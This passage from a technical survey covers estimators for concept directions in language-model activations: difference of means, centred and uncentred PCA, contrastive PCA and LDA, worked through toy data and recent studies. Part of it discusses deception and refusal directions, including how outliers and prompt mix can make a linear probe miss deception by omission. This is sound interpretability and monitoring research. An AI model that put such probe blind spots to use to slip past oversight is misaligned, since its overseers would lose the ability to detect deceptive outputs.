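because the cross terms vanish. The left side is the uncentred second moment. Standard PCA centres the data first, which removes $\bar d\,\bar d^\top$ and leaves $C$. But $\bar d$ is the difference of means, so centring removes the contrast that all the pairs share. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the mean would recover it perfectly, while $C$ would be zero and centred PCA would have no direction to find.

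A third option is to multiply some of the differences by −1 before running PCA. This leaves each $d_i d_i^\top$ unchanged but moves the average towards zero, so centring removes less. If we flip a random share $p$ of the signs in a large dataset, the covariance becomes

$$C + 4p(1-p)\,\bar d\,\bar d^\top$$

With $p = 1/2$, this equals the uncentred second moment. Zou and colleagues alternate the signs in this way for what they call functions, such as lying. For concepts, such as truthfulness, they usually pair unlabelled prompts at random and subtract one from the other. The covariance of these random differences is twice the covariance of the activations, so this version estimates the same directions as a fourth procedure, PCA on all activations pooled.

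The table shows the matrix each procedure uses and the procedure's error on the toy data. $W$ is the average covariance within the two classes, which are equal in size.

| Procedure | Matrix | Error on the toy data |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on pooled activations | $W + \tfrac14\bar d\,\bar d^\top$ | 83° |
| Centred PCA on differences | $C$ | 90° |
| Uncentred PCA on differences | $C + \bar d\,\bar d^\top$ | 77° |
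| PCA on differences with alternating signs | About $C + \bar d\,\bar d^\top$ | 76° |
| Difference of means, for comparison | None | 45° |

For the toy differences, the two parts of the second moment are

$$\bar d\,\bar d^\top = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix}$$

All five pairs differ by exactly 2 on the concept axis, so that axis has no variance, and centred PCA returns the format axis. Restoring the mean term helps only a little because 16 is large compared with 4. With only five pairs, the result for random signs also depends on which signs we draw, ranging from 68 to 90 degrees.

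Published names for these methods can be misleading. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) offer two versions in their steering software, EasySteer. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, which leaves half the difference and its negative. These average to zero, so this version is equivalent to *uncentred* PCA on the differences. "Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the differences, and a standard PCA routine will centre them and so remove the shared contrast. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models towards particular human values, also applies PCA to the differences, but it is unclear from the description whether it centres them.

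PCA sometimes does better than the mean. Xu and colleagues found that it did on one truthfulness test with a Llama model, and PCA on differences was the strongest method in the main comparison in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026).

### When the shared contrast comes first

Uncentred PCA returns approximately the mean direction if the squared length of $\bar d$ is large compared with the variance in other directions. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give a sufficient condition. If $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $C$, the first component has a cosine of at least $c$ with the mean direction, up to sign, whenever

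$$\lVert\bar d\,\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{1-c^2}$$

The squared length of the mean must be about 5.3 times the gap between the eigenvalues to guarantee a cosine of 0.9. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would not help meet this condition. Kim and You suggest that their inequality becomes easier to satisfy as the number of samples grows, but they state it with the eigenvalues of an unscaled matrix, which grow in proportion to the number of samples, so the two effects cancel.

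Pooled PCA is less likely to find the contrast, because its matrix contains only a quarter of $\bar d\,\bar d^\top$. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a typical prompt is five times as far from its class average as the class averages are from each other. The total variance within the classes is then $25\lVert\bar d\,\rVert^2$. If little of that variance lies along the contrast, any unrelated direction with more than 1% of the total will come before the contrast. In the Qwen2.5-7B activations described earlier, a single coordinate held 59% of the variance.

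Well-matched pairs reduce this problem because subtraction cancels the content their members share, which reduces $C$ without reducing $\bar d$. Zou and colleagues also report that pairing can improve the results when the two prompts are similar except for the concept.

Kim and You treat PCA without centring as an incorrect implementation. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, is more neutral, noting that many researchers advocate working with non-centred data and that PCA can use the non-central second moment. For labelled contrast pairs, the mean is usually the signal we want, so omitting centring is reasonable. Xenos and colleagues keep a similar term in a method that also subtracts background variation. Their matrix for each class includes the class's displacement from the grand mean as well as its internal variation.

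### Prompts count by squared distance

PCA is even more sensitive to extreme prompts than the mean is, because a pair's share of the variance along a principal component depends on the *square* of its projection on that component, while its share of the mean depends on its unsquared projection on the mean direction. In the toy data, the fifth pair accounts for 60% of the difference of means but 99% of the second moment along the first uncentred component.

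The uncentred PCA direction is 45 degrees off once the fifth prompt's format value reaches about 4.5, much less than the 10 needed to turn the difference of means that far.

The contrast is larger for a group of similar outliers. In the earlier example, nine of 450 positive prompts shared an offset and turned the difference of means by about 11 degrees. If the remaining variation is equal in all directions, the same nine prompts turn the first uncentred component by 79 degrees, so that component mostly represents what the nine prompts have in common.

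Zou and colleagues normalise each difference before applying PCA. If this means scaling it to length one, the error of uncentred PCA on the toy data falls from 77 degrees to 4, compared with 13 degrees for the average of the normalised differences. Four of the five unit vectors point along the concept axis, and the fifth is nearly perpendicular to them, so it mostly contributes to the second component instead of tilting the first. Centred PCA is still 51 degrees off after normalising.

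Uncentred PCA has a clear advantage over the mean when some labels are swapped. Swapped labels shorten the difference of means but don't change the second moment, so they would leave the first uncentred component unchanged. By the formula for random signs, swapping 30% of the labels would restore 84% of the shared contrast to *centred* PCA, which could therefore find the concept more easily than if every label were correct.

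### The sign and length of a component

If $w$ maximises the variance, so does $-w$. PCA therefore cannot determine which end of a refusal direction corresponds to refusing, and steering with the wrong sign would have the opposite of the intended effect.

Xu and colleagues compare the two classes' average projections on $w$ and reverse $w$ if the negatives have the higher average. The difference between these averages is $w^\top\bar d$, so the difference of means determines the sign. This rule is reliable when $w$ is reasonably close to the mean direction, but a few prompts can decide the sign when the two are nearly perpendicular. In the toy data, without the fifth positive, both classes would average zero on the format axis, so this one prompt determines both the direction that centred PCA returns and its sign.

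Zou and colleagues also use labels to choose the direction's sign, even when they run PCA without them, so an unsupervised method may still need a few labels before its direction is usable.

A principal component also has length one by convention, so its length doesn't show how far apart the classes are. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) aligns the signs of the leading components of the centred differences, averages them with weights proportional to the variance they explain, and rescales the result to the length of the difference of means. Rescaling makes the intervention comparable in size to one that uses the difference of means, but it can't restore a shared contrast that the components don't contain.

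### How much of the mean survives centring

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of the mean contrast that centred PCA recovers. Its method corrects behaviours such as unnecessary tool calls by editing the model's final activation just before the unembedding matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

One method subtracts the activation for a desirable completion from the activation for an undesirable one, centres these differences, and keeps at most eight principal components. At inference, it shrinks, removes or reverses the part of the activation that lies in the subspace spanned by these components. The components' arbitrary signs don't matter here, because flipping a component's sign doesn't change the subspace.

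He and colleagues centre by default to reduce the influence of response format, tone and other differences common to all pairs. They recognise that the common part may also include the behaviour itself. If the columns of $V$ are the chosen components, the share of the mean's squared length that lies in their subspace is

$$q = \frac{\lVert V^\top\bar d\,\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar d\,\rVert^2}$$

On a tool-use benchmark, they obtained the following values:

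| Model | Four components | Eight components | Angle between the mean and the eight-component subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.0% | 49° |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 62.1% | 38° |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 67.0% | 79.6% | 27° |

Eight random directions in Llama's 3,072 dimensions would capture about 0.3%, so even 43.0% is a large overlap. Centring removes the average contrast but not the variation in its strength, so if some pairs show the contrast more strongly than others, part of the centred variation still lies along the mean direction.

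To test whether the missing part mattered, He and colleagues made the normalised mean direction one basis vector and took the others from centred variation perpendicular to it. They compared the two subspaces on Llama at the same number of dimensions, removing the whole component in each case. With four dimensions, including the mean direction raised the share of correct decisions about whether to call a tool from 64.2% to 65.7%, and the share of necessary tool calls the model still made from 94.1% to 97.0%. With eight, the shares rose from 65.6% to 66.8% and from 94.0% to 97.5%, respectively.

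The accuracy gains are small but consistent with the geometry. He and colleagues suggest that Llama represents the switch into tool-calling along one stable direction, while the centred components mostly reflect which tool it calls and with what arguments. On this task, they used the version with the mean for Llama but not for Qwen or Gemma, so we don't know whether those two would gain less, as their larger overlaps would predict.

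Their study also includes a baseline, named after *Representation Engineering*, that uses the first principal component of centred paired differences. Zou and colleagues' original method first alternates the signs of the differences, so it keeps most of the contrast that the pairs share. A poor score for this baseline would therefore not show that the original method works poorly.

### A direction unrelated to its concept

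Centring the differences can remove the concept entirely. The blogger bamdad found this problem with an open-source steering library and described it in *Two bugs in repeng*. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans.", and the negatives used a list of unrelated baseline words. Every difference then has the form $h^+ - h_i^-$ with a fixed $h^+$, so subtracting the average difference cancels $h^+$ and leaves only the variation among the negatives.

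When the positive prompt was constant, the library's PCA option returned the first principal component of the negatives alone. The absolute cosine between the library's direction and that component was 1.000 at every layer, so the same list of baseline words would have produced the same direction for volcanoes as for honesty. PCA directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means. bamdad makes no claim about the library's normal use, where both prompts vary.

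As the low agreement between halves illustrates, the first component is poorly determined when the two largest variances are nearly equal, and a small change in the prompts can then change its direction a lot. Comparing random halves is a useful check, but it can't establish that a stable component represents the intended concept.

The same post also reports that identical inputs gave different vectors from one run to the next, because the library used a randomised algorithm to find the first component and did not fix the random seed. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. An exact solver removes this source of variation, and bamdad submitted a one-line change to use one.

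### When centring removes the right thing

Centring is useful when the difference shared by all pairs is unwanted and the concept changes sign from pair to pair. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding a truth direction without labels, uses pairs of this kind. It adds "label: positive" to one copy of each example and "label: negative" to another. One label is correct, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

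Let $a$ be the effect of changing the label word and $t$ the effect of changing a false label to a true one. Ignoring other variation, each difference is

$$d_i = a + s_i t$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if the positive label is correct and $-1$ if the negative one is. If each is correct half of the time, the mean difference is $a$ and the covariance is $tt^\top$. The difference of means would return the label word, while centred PCA would return truth. CCS goes slightly further and standardises each group of activations separately before comparing them.

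The LessWrong forum post *contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast* reports that PCA on these differences does almost as well as CCS, which uses a specially designed objective. The first component reached an average accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. The post suggests that the remaining gap may exist because CCS also fits a threshold, whereas the PCA classifier used a fixed threshold of zero.

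The similarity is less surprising once we expand the variance that PCA maximises. If $X$ and $Y$ are the scores of the two copies along some direction, and both have an average of zero, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the third is large when the two copies receive opposite scores. CCS's objective rewards the same two properties, confidence and consistency.

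PCA without labels still depends on which examples we choose. Zou and colleagues report that a small share of their runs had much lower accuracy than average because the sampled prompts shared a superficial feature, which the first component captured. They typically used between 5 and 128 pairs, far fewer than the number of activation dimensions.

### Concepts in low-variance directions

PCA will also miss a concept if the model represents it along directions that vary little. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, report evidence of this for word-level concepts in 17 base models. They computed differences of means for 27 concepts, including verb forms, grammatical contrasts and translations between languages. They then measured how each vector was distributed among the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance, which describes how the vectors for different tokens vary.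 (They actually used the uncentred second moment, but centring made little difference.)

The concept vectors lay mostly in low-variance directions in all 17 models. On average, the highest-variance directions that together account for about 93% of the total variance contain only half of a concept vector's squared length.

Random vectors show a weaker version of the same pattern, with a corresponding figure of about 76%, because a few directions hold much of the variance and a random vector has most of its length in the many others. The fairer test is whether concept vectors lie further towards the low-variance end than random vectors do. By the study's main measure, they did in 13 of the 17 models, the exceptions being two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Random vectors reproduce roughly 70% of the average effect on that measure, so the result for all 17 models overstates how much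 the pattern is specific to concepts.

Subtracting one word's activation from another could cancel high-variance content and leave a difference that lies mostly in low-variance directions. To check this, the researchers examined sparse-autoencoder features in three models and logistic-regression probe weights in two, neither of which involves subtraction. Both also lay mostly in low-variance directions.

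Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal conclude that PCA-based analyses risk missing concepts. This is plausible for PCA on activations from ordinary text, if the activations vary most in the same directions as the token vectors. But they did not test the covariance of the activations, and their results don't show whether the pattern extends to abstract concepts such as honesty, or that PCA fails on contrast pairs. A dataset built to vary one behaviour adds variance along that behaviour's direction, and good pairing removes variance in other directions, so a concept that varies little in ordinary text may still be the first principal component of contrast-pair data.

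### Looking beyond the first component

PCA can be useful even when the first component does not capture the concept. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pooled activations from thousands of translated sentence pairs, centred them, and kept the first 150 components. For each component, Srivastav computed Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two languages' average scores divided by their typical spread. Srivastav then used the component with the largest absolute $d$ as the language direction and chose its sign so that the target language scored higher.

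At one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, using the selected component to steer from English to Chinese produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. The component also steered that model more successfully than the difference of means when the interventions were matched in size.

On the toy data, this procedure works much better than taking the first component. The first pooled component is 83 degrees from the concept axis and has a Cohen's $d$ below 1. The second is 7 degrees off and has a Cohen's $d$ of about 5, so the rule selects it. The example is unusually favourable because in two dimensions the second component must be perpendicular to the first. In real activations, the concept may be spread over many components, so choosing one could lose part of it. The procedure would miss a concept that lies entirely outside the first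 150 components.

Selecting components by class separation also uses labels, so it loses PCA's advantage of not needing them, but the components can still separate kinds of variation that a mean combines. If the fifth toy prompt's value of 10 represents deception by omission, the mean merges omission with outright lying, while the first pooled component is almost entirely omission. The selection rule would then discard the component that shows the minority behaviour most clearly. The prompts that score highest and lowest on a high-variance component are worth reading before the component is dropped.

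## Contrastive PCA and other estimators that use the covariance

PCA returns the direction of largest variance, even when that variance comes from the topic or format of the prompts. If a second set of prompts varies in the same unwanted ways but doesn't contain the concept, we can subtract its covariance first. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, introduced this method as contrastive PCA. If $C_T$ is the covariance of the target dataset and $C_B$ that of the background, the method finds the unit vector $w$ that maximises

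$$w^\top\left(C_T - a\,C_B\right)w$$

The solution is the eigenvector of $C_T - aC_B$ with the largest eigenvalue. At $a=0$ this is ordinary PCA on the target, and a larger $a$ penalises directions in which the background varies. As $a$ grows without limit, the solution approaches the direction with the most target variance among those with no background variance. With 450 background prompts and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,647 dimensions have no background variance, because there are too few prompts to cover them.

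Abid and colleagues superimposed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The first two principal components mostly reflected the grass. With other grass photographs as the background and $a=2$, contrastive PCA separated the images into two clusters by digit. Photographs of sky worked about as well, because their pixels vary together in a similar way. A set of background prompts therefore needs roughly the right covariance, but its prompts don't have to match the target prompts one for one.

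### Why subtracting one class from the other fails

The obvious setup for contrastive PCA, with the behaviour prompts as the target and the prompts without the behaviour as the background, does not use the difference between the class means, because a covariance measures variation around a dataset's own average. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review by Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), states the usual assumption that each dataset "has been centered independently". If the two classes differ only in their means, they have the same covariance $C$, and the subtraction leaves $(1-a)C$, which doesn't contain the difference of means $d$ at any value of $a$.

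Abid and colleagues designed the method to find subgroups within the target, and they note that it does not try to tell the target from the background. To find a contrast between classes, we can pool both classes as the target. If a share $p$ of the prompts is positive, the pooled covariance is

$$C_{\text{pool}} = p\,C_+ + (1-p)\,C_- + p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top$$

The last term contains the concept. Its coefficient is largest, at 1/4, when the classes are balanced, and falls to about 0.02 if only 2% of the prompts are positive. If the background has the same covariance as each class, subtracting that covariance with $a=1$ leaves only this term, whose top eigenvector is the difference of means.

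In the five-pair example, the positives have covariance $\operatorname{diag}(0, 16.4)$ and the negatives $\operatorname{diag}(0, 0.4)$. Subtracting one from the other at $a=1$ gives $\operatorname{diag}(0,16)$, so the method returns the format axis, 90 degrees off. Pooling all ten prompts gives

$$C_{\text{pool}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&9.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The concept axis now has a variance of 1, but the format axis still has much more.

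### The background decides which variation to ignore

Suppose we collect background prompts without the concept. One in ten has the unusual format and a value of 10 on axis 2, while the rest have a value of 0, so the background covariance is $\operatorname{diag}(0,9)$. We could instead reuse the toy negatives, none of which has the unusual format.

| Background | $a$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83° |
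| One prompt in ten has the unusual format | 1 | 37° |
| One prompt in ten has the unusual format | 2 | 6° |
| Toy negatives | 1 | 83° |
| Toy negatives | 2 | 83° |

The toy negatives barely help, because they contain almost none of the variation we want to remove. Raising $a$ to 45 would reduce their error to 6 degrees, but in a real activation space it would also multiply the penalty on every other direction in which the negatives vary.

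A median ignores the fifth prompt because it is in the minority, whereas contrastive PCA ignores it only if the background contains similar prompts. This helps when the researcher knows which variation is irrelevant and can build a background from prompts with the same templates and topics but without the behaviour. The risk is that the background contains the behaviour unnoticed. For example, if axis 2 stood for deception by omission, and one in ten "ordinary" background replies misled by omission, the method would remove omission from the direction as effectively as it removed the format.

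### Choosing the amount to subtract

Abid and colleagues try 40 values of $a$, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 1,000. They group the resulting subspaces by the angles between them and show the user one from each group to choose from.

If the covariances were known exactly and the background contained only the unwanted variation, $a=1$ would be enough. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that finite samples require a larger $a$, because the sampling error of a variance grows with the variance. Errors in high-variance directions can be larger than the whole signal in a low-variance one.

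This could easily happen with activations. Suppose a typical prompt is five times as far from its class average as the class averages are from each other, and one irrelevant coordinate holds 59% of the variance, the share reported earlier for Qwen2.5-7B. With 900 target prompts and 450 separate background prompts, the difference between the two estimates of that coordinate's variance would have a standard deviation of about $1.2\lVert d\rVert^2$ by chance, even for Gaussian data, while the concept contributes only $0.25\lVert d\rVert^2$.

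Setting $a$ above 1 penalises high-variance directions further, but the range that works can be narrow. In one of de Oliveira and colleagues' simulations, $a=2.6$ gave the right answer but 2.2 and 3.0 did not. They also compared happy and angry faces with neutral faces of the same people. The automatic procedure returned $a=0.2$, which separated the faces by skin colour, and $a=1.7$, which separated them by expression. The clusters were cleaner at 0.2, so clean clusters are poor evidence that $a$ is right. A researcher with labelled contrast pairs can instead choose $a$ by performance on held-out prompts.

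De Oliveira and colleagues' generalised contrastive PCA replaces the difference in variance with a ratio, which removes $a$. One version maximises

$$\frac{w^\top(C_T-C_B)\,w}{w^\top(C_T+C_B)\,w}$$

and two others use $C_B$ alone in the denominator, with either $C_T$ or $C_T-C_B$ above it. All three are increasing functions of the target variance divided by the background variance, so they have the same first component unless the user adds further constraints.

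The ratio still depends on the background. If we add a variance of 0.1 along the concept axis to both toy backgrounds, the error is about 1 degree when the background includes the unusual format and 57 degrees when it doesn't.

Ratios are also unreliable when there are few prompts. De Oliveira and colleagues' software discards directions in which the combined data don't vary, but it keeps directions in which only the background doesn't vary, and the ratio above reaches its maximum of 1 in all of these. With 900 target prompts, 450 different background prompts and 4,096 coordinates, every direction in a space of roughly 900 dimensions would share that maximum. We would have to reduce the number of dimensions or stabilise the covariances before using the ratio.

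### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also divides by a variance. It finds the direction with the largest squared gap between the class averages relative to the variance within the classes. If $W$ is the average covariance within the classes, weighted by their sizes, the solution is

$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto W^{-1}d$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label. Braun notes that LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means if the class covariances are equal and spherical, meaning that activations within each class vary equally in every direction.

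If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC than LDA, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 2) and the variances within each class are 1 and 9. The difference of means then has an AUROC of 0.81, and LDA has 0.93. With unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression also finds the LDA direction. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that logistic regression can be more flexible when the Gaussian model is wrong.

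Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025) observe in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* that generalised contrastive PCA and LDA solve the same kind of equation, $Aw=\lambda Bw$. (Their printed proof omits a square root of $B$, but the equivalence holds once we restore it.) De Oliveira and Sjulson (2025) accept this in their reply, *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"*, but argue that LDA learns to predict the labels, whereas contrastive PCA uses them only to decide which data to compare.

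For a pooled target, we can make the connection exact. If the background covariance is $W$, the ratio of target to background variance is

$$\frac{w^\top C_{\text{pool}}\,w}{w^\top W w} = 1 + p(1-p)\frac{(w^\top d)^2}{w^\top W w}$$

Maximising this is the LDA problem, so generalised contrastive PCA returns the LDA direction. Ordinary contrastive PCA with the same background returns

$$w \propto \left(\lambda I + (a-1)W\right)^{-1}d$$

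where $\lambda$ is the top eigenvalue. At $a=1$ this is the difference of means. Increasing $a$ turns it towards LDA, which it reaches exactly at $a = 1+p(1-p)\,d^\top W^{-1}d$. A still larger $a$ overshoots, turning the direction towards whatever varies least. In the example with variances of 1 and 9 and balanced classes, the LDA direction corresponds to $a\approx2.1$.

### Reading a concept and changing it

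*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes a filter, the direction from which we can read a concept most easily, from a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A linear probe is a filter, and the difference of means $d$ is a pattern. LDA also gives a filter, and multiplying that filter by $W$ gives back the pattern $d$.

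The same work used a one-parameter family running from the filter to the pattern on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which bird type correlates with scenery. Results improved steadily as the parameter moved towards the pattern, which supports using the difference of means to specify a concept. This evidence comes from a single image dataset, and language-model activations may behave differently.

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) also uses LDA for steering. It computes $W^{-1}d$ from activations on true and fallacious reasoning and uses it as a "purified" steering vector. This removes high-variance noise but loses the worst-case guarantee of the true difference of means. If $W$ is far from spherical, a model's linear readout of the concept could have a positive inner product with $d$ and a negative one with $W^{-1}d$. Steering with $W^{-1}d$ would then move the model's score for the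 concept the wrong way.

### Why the inverse needs shrinkage

In the toy data, $W=\operatorname{diag}(0,8.4)$ has no inverse because neither class varies on the concept axis. Real data has the same problem whenever there are fewer prompts than coordinates. With 450 prompts in each class, $W$ has variance in at most 898 dimensions, so at least 3,198 of the 4,096 dimensions appear to have none. Along the part of $d$ that lies in those dimensions, all training positives have one score and all training negatives have another. A classifier could therefore separate the training prompts perfectly using chance differences.

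Shrinkage replaces $W$ with a mixture of $W$ and a simpler matrix:

$$\widehat W = (1-\gamma)W + \gamma\tau I$$

where $\tau$ is the average variance per coordinate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses this form to connect LDA at $\gamma=0$ with the difference of means at $\gamma=1$. On the toy data, the error is 3 degrees at $\gamma=0.1$, 18 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 45 at $\gamma=1$. Less shrinkage works better here only because the concept axis happens to have no variance within the classes.

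The Ledoit–Wolf estimator chooses $\gamma$ from the data by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses this estimator for LDA probes and explains that the estimator shrinks the covariance strongly only when sampling noise is large relative to the structure that shrinking would remove. The $\gamma$ that minimises covariance error may not give the best probe, so checking $\gamma$ on held-out prompts is still worthwhile.

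With very small datasets, the way Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is applied matters. *Generalizable Probes* shrinks each class's covariance separately, as a widely used software library does. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) instead pools the deviations from both class means before shrinking, because the separate version fails with two examples per class. Two points lie equally far from their mean in opposite directions, so they give identical estimates of the covariance. Ledoit–Wolf calculates sampling noise from the differences between these estimates, so it gets zero and doesn't shrink at all.

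*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) shrinks the covariance towards its diagonal rather than towards a spherical matrix. This keeps each coordinate's variance and weakens only the correlations, which seems preferable for models with a few enormous coordinates. If one coordinate holds 59% of the variance, the spherical target $\tau$ is about 2.4 times the average variance of the others, so even moderate shrinkage can obscure differences among them. Using only the diagonal is close to standardising each coordinate before probing.

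Shrinkage has a drawback when a concept lies in low-variance directions, because it reduces the extra weight that LDA gives them. With few prompts, though, the small variances that determine this weight are hard to estimate. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal found that word-level concepts lie in low-variance directions, and that this pattern is nearly absent at the embedding layer and strengthens later in the model.

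### Which prompts control each estimator

As in ordinary PCA, each prompt is weighted by its squared distance from the mean, so the fifth toy positive supplies 86% of the pooled variance on the format axis and 76% of the variance within the classes. In contrastive PCA, an extreme target prompt therefore turns the direction toward itself, while an extreme background prompt turns it away, and the background prompt's effect is multiplied by $a$. If one background prompt in ten shows the concept with a value of 2, the background variance on the concept axis is 0.36. At $a=2$, subtracting the scaled background variance removes 72% of the concept's variance in the pooled toy data.

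LDA responds to outliers in a less obvious way, because an outlier changes both $d$ and $W$. Suppose we give the concept axis a within-class variance of 0.4, so that the inverse exists, and vary only the fifth positive's format value:

| Fifth positive's format value | Error of difference of means | Error of LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11° | 6° |
| 10 | 45° | 3° |
| 100 | 84° | 0.3° |

The format difference grows in proportion to the outlier's value, but the variance grows with its square, so LDA gives the axis less and less weight. A moderate outlier therefore does more harm than an extreme one. If axis 2 represents omission, LDA suppresses the rare behaviour for the same reason. When the outlier's value is 10, a response at (0, 10), which misleads purely by omission, scores 2.4, while a plain lie at (2, 0) scores 10. A threshold halfway between the class averages would be about 5.2, so the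 probe would miss the omission.

An extreme example of the concept itself can distort LDA more than it distorts the mean. If we move the fifth positive in the original toy data to (12, 0) and the first to (2, 0.5), the difference of means is (4, 0.1), which is only 1.4 degrees off, but LDA is 35 degrees off. The extreme prompt raises the within-class variance along the concept axis to 8, and LDA divides by that variance, so the small format difference gets too much weight. LDA users should therefore also check for outliers along the concept direction.

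We could estimate the covariances robustly, but this is harder than estimating a mean robustly, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Hawke and colleagues describe a contrastive model that assumes heavy-tailed Student-t noise and so gives outliers less weight. But the model fits a separate mean to each dataset, so using one class as the target and the other as the background would again leave out the difference of means.

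### Tests on language-model activations

Only a few papers, all recent, have used contrastive covariances on language models, and they differ in what they subtract. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) studies attention heads, which compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors to determine which tokens to read from. For each query, it constructs one key that matches on a chosen variable and one that doesn't, while holding a second variable fixed. Subtracting one query–key covariance from the other isolates the chosen variable's subspace. This controls the choice of background, but the result describes an attention head and isn't a direction for steering a behaviour.

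Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, look for truth directions in Llama-2-7b without labels. As in contrast-consistent search, they centre the first members of the pairs separately from the second members to remove the constant effect of the label word. They then subtract the variation of the activations from the variation of the paired differences. This leaves only the products between the two members of each pair, so the top eigenvector is a direction along which the two members have strongly opposed scores.

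On activations from the full stop after each statement, subtracting made a large difference on three of the nine datasets:

| Dataset | PCA on paired differences | After subtracting the activations' variation |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 51% | 99% |
| Numerical comparisons | 56% | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% |

In these cases, PCA still captured the concept, but in a later component. Its second component classified the city statements with 97% accuracy and the reviews with 92%, and its fourth classified the comparisons with 94%. Subtraction made the relevant direction the first component. On most of the other datasets the two methods gave similar results, and a version based on ratios did about as well as the version based on differences.

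Subtraction did not help on COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, where accuracy stayed near chance. Two large eigenvalues suggested that the pairs differed in more than one way. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the first direction mostly tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

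The most direct evidence on steering comes from Xenos and colleagues, who use contrastive PCA to filter the difference of means instead of replacing it. They measure each class's mean displacement $\delta_c$ from the average of all class means, and define its scatter as $S_c=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^\top$, where $\Sigma_c$ is its covariance. For target class $t$ they compute

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{m}\sum_{c\ne t}S_c$$

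where $m$ is the number of other classes and $r$ plays the role of $a$. They keep the top $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ and project $\delta_t$ onto their span. The mean supplies the vector's sign and length.

In their experiment with skewed topics, about 90% of the examples came from one of five topic groups. Filtering reduced the steering vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised its score from 0.306 to 0.543, on a scale from 0 to 2. Explicitly removing the known topic direction gave a score of 0.583. Filtering therefore recovered most of the loss without topic labels, at least for these ten concepts.

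In the main comparison, the method was the best activation steering method in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, a collection of varied concepts, it scored 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 0.53 for PCA, though a written prompt scored 1.03. Xenos and colleagues tuned $k$ and $r$ for each concept, and the difference of means has no equivalent settings. With $k=32$ and $r=1$ fixed for all concepts, the method still beat every activation baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations, so tuning can't explain most of the advantage.

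The number of other classes also matters. With only one other class, the two classes' displacements from their shared centre are equal and opposite, so $\delta_t\delta_t^\top$ cancels completely at $r=1$. With $m$ other classes, the subtraction removes as little as $r/m^2$ of the target's squared displacement. This may help explain why adding 5 to 10 unrelated concepts improved AxBench scores markedly over using only the concept-free class. Scores peaked at 20 added concepts and fell at 50, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts similar to the target, and the method then removes the content they share with it.

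None of these studies involved deliberately adding examples of the target behaviour to the background, so the argument about that kind of contamination still depends on the algebra.

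## How the mix of prompts biases refusal, toxicity and deception directions

In earlier examples, a few outlier prompts pulled the estimate away from the direction given by the rest. A direction can also be wrong because of something that most prompts in a set share. If nearly every harmful prompt uses role-play and nearly every harmless one is a plain request, the difference of means is partly a role-play direction, and no single prompt causes the error.

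### How a mean weights each form of a behaviour

Suppose a behaviour takes several forms, and form $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the positives. If $v_k$ is the average activation for that form minus the average over all negatives, the difference of means is

$$v = \sum_k p_k v_k$$

In the toy data, if the fifth prompt misleads by omission and the other four are outright lies, the mean is $0.8\,(2,0) + 0.2\,(2,10) = (2,2)$. Adding four more outright lies would turn the direction from 45 to 29 degrees, even though neither kind of deception has changed.

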